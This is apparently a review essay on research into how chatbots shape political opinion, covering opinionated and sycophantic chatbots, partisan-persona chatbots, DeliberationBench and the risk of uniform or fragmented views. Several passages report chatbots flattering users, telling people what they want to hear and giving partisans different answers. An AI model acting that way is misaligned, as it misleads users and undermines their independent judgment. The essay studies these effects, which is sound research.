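*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* tested how talking to a chatbot about an issue affects a person's later discussion of it. In the experiment, 83 people prepared by talking to a chatbot that gave both sides, agreed with them or opposed them, and then discussed the same issue online with another person.

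| Chatbot | Average trust in it | People who changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

The opposing chatbot changed the most minds, though people trusted it less. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner, the opposite of what we would expect if flattery made people arrogant. Both results need a larger study, because the 83 people were split into three groups, and only about 16 people (59%) changed their minds in the opposing chatbot's group, compared with about 9 in each of the others. It is also debatable whether changing one's mind is an improvement, since some people may have found a better argument while others may just have tired of defending themselves.

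The concern about flattery is stronger for personal conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five experiments with 3,075 people. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

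In another of the experiments, 1,364 people either used one of three chatbots every other day for three weeks or used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, but they spent no less time with others. The difference in satisfaction is small, and this comparison alone doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered it or the neutral one raised it.

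These conversations were about relationships, careers and habits, so applying the results to politics takes some guesswork. A tenant who can discuss rent control with a chatbot without explaining her view at length may find it more tiresome to explain that view to her landlord. But people already avoid political arguments often, and it isn't clear that a chatbot would make them avoid many more.

Chatbots can also reduce hostility between parties, at least briefly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot shared the participant's party and whether it agreed with them. They expected surprising combinations, such as a chatbot from the other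 party that agreed with the participant, to have the most effect, because people already assume that the other party disagrees with them.

Before the conversation, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced this gap by 5.3 points, or 11%, compared with talking to one from their own party that agreed. People mostly became warmer towards the other party. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced the gap by 3.1 points, but mainly because people felt colder towards their own party. Whether a democracy benefits when the gap shrinks in this second way is a matter of opinion.

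Participants' positions on the issue didn't change, and the effects on warmth had disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again at least four weeks later. People also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so it's unlikely that many would seek them out. Kim and colleagues present the chatbot as a research tool, not as a way to heal political divisions. Ordinary chatbots don't claim to belong to a party, and a company that had its chatbot pose as a friendly Republican would give people a new reason for distrust.

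### Which influence is acceptable?

Even a balanced answer can change opinions, so some influence has to be acceptable. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tried to find a standard for acceptable influence that doesn't require agreement on which opinions are right. They compared how chatbots change people's views with how careful discussion among citizens changes them.

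Hewitt and colleagues use the deliberative poll as their standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed it in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing material. The participants then discuss the issue in small groups, question experts with opposing views and retake the survey. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this process favours no party in advance, exposes people to facts they would otherwise miss and changes minds through reasons that people accept for themselves.

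The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The topics included taxes, benefits, climate, voting rules and how chatbots should behave. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the topics, and the rest talked about travel. For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far average support moved after the chats and how far it had moved in the original poll.

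The two sets of shifts were positively related (p = 0.02 for the questions about US policy and p = 0.01 for those about AI). Where deliberation had increased support for a proposal, talking to a chatbot tended to increase it too. The researchers found no such relationship among people who talked about travel, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered.

A correlation of this kind does not measure how large the chatbot's effect was or whether it divided people further. Suppose deliberation changed average support for three proposals by +0.6, +0.1 and −0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and a chatbot changed it by +0.3, +0.05 and −0.2. The correlation would be perfect even though the chatbot's effect was half as large. It would also be perfect if the chatbot had pushed supporters and opponents of each proposal further apart, as long as the average changes stayed the same.

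In the original polls, deliberation brought people's opinions on the policy questions closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points. After the chats, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points and the party gap barely changed (+0.03). The rise in standard deviation was not significantly larger than in the group that talked about travel (p = 0.07), so the evidence that the chats drove people apart is weaker than the evidence that they failed to bring them together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than fellow citizens from the other party do, but they didn't test this.

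A deeper problem is that a process can produce the right results without being legitimate. People trust a jury because of how it reaches its verdict, and tossing a coin would not be a fair trial even if it happened to give the same verdicts. Similarly, a chatbot doesn't become legitimate by moving opinion in the direction that a fair discussion would have. Hewitt and colleagues partly accept this, writing that the underlying mechanisms may differ, that a match is only initial evidence of acceptable influence, and that developers shouldn't train models to score well on the benchmark.

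The researchers also accept that a chatbot could be right to differ, for example if it knew a relevant fact that the briefing material left out. Experts had to choose that material, and the polls go out of date. They excluded immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. Half of the 12 topics they kept are about chatbots.

DeliberationBench therefore seems more useful for flagging troubling influence than for certifying that a chatbot's influence is acceptable. If a chatbot moved people strongly away from the result of a deliberative poll on, say, how far governments should regulate AI companies, its maker would need to explain why. If it moved them toward that result, we would still want to know how it persuaded them. The maximum equal approval test has a different weakness. It measures whether both sides like an answer, but not how the answer affects them.

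### One opinion for everyone, or a chatbot for each side?

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, worry that chatbots narrow people's beliefs by presenting a single finished answer in one authoritative voice. They propose that chatbots show several characters with different views side by side. Their paper reviews existing research and contains no new data, but some evidence does support their concern. Most models lean the same way by default, and in DeliberationBench the six models had much the same effect on people's views. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, found that people who saw an AI summary in their search results were less likely to visit other websites, where they might have found a different view.

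However, a uniform influence doesn't necessarily produce uniform opinions. Suppose support for rent control averages 55 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. If chatbots lowered everyone's support by 1.5 points, the average would fall to 53.5 but people would disagree as much as before. Opinions would converge only if chatbots pulled people towards a common position. For example, if the chatbots' position was 40 and each person moved a tenth of the way there, the results would be:

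new average = 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 40 = 53.5

new standard deviation = 0.9 × 25 = 22.5

The average is the same in both cases, but only the second makes opinion more uniform. DeliberationBench found that opinions spread out slightly, but in the money and investment decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied, people with opposite leanings moved closer together.

The companies could gain influence even if opinions never converged. Suppose their chatbots had a slant that won over a net 5% of the people who asked about an election. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that, in October 2026, 8% of US adults had used chatbots this way. If voters did so at the same rate, the slant would shift 0.4% of the vote (0.08 × 5%), which would matter only in a very close race. But Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans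 had used AI to look up election information, which would make the shift 2%. The effect could be larger in local races, where voters have few other sources.

A chatbot can recommend some parties more than others without its company intending it. OpenAI, for example, has no obvious reason to promote the Red–Green Alliance in Denmark. The imbalance can come from how often the training text mentions each party, and a party that loses votes as a result has no editor to complain to.

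The opposite fear is that people on each side will adopt a chatbot that shares their politics, as many do with newspapers and television channels. They already have some choice. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found a leftward tone in Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and a rightward one in Grok. But Americans who rated Grok's answers without knowing their source thought the answers leaned left, so even the direction of Grok's lean is disputed.

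People also seem willing to choose chatbots that agree with them. In the fact-checking experiment by He and colleagues, most liberals and conservatives picked the chatbot that shared their politics. In one of the sycophancy experiments, 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to keep using the one that agreed with them. But choosing between chatbots in a study takes no effort, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets would have to open another product to get different politics. Republicans and Democrats are also about equally likely to trust chatbots, which suggests that the chatbot market hasn't yet divided along party lines as American news did.

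Opinion could fragment even if everyone used the same product. In the audit by Törnberg and Schimmel, the same models gave Republicans and Democrats different answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes an MIT project studying whether this happens with election questions. The researchers say it is too early to draw conclusions about systematic bias, but they warn voters not to treat AI as a neutral source. This fragmentation would be harder to notice than the kind that comes from partisan television, where viewers can see that other channels exist.

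Chatbots could make public opinion more uniform on some questions and more divided on others. A voter who asks about an obscure measure on sewer bonds probably reveals nothing about her politics, so she gets much the same default answer as everyone else. But if she has told the chatbot what she thinks about abortion, it may adapt its answers on that subject to her views. One company could also influence both sides of a debate by giving each a different answer.

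To find out, researchers would need to track the average and the spread of opinion separately on each issue. They could pay randomly chosen people to use a chatbot for political questions for several months before an election and compare them with people they hadn't paid. If chatbots make opinion uniform, the spread should shrink in the paid group, particularly on unfamiliar issues. If chatbots divide people, the gap between the parties' supporters should grow, and researchers could check the chat logs to see whether the two sides had chosen different products or received different answers from the same one.
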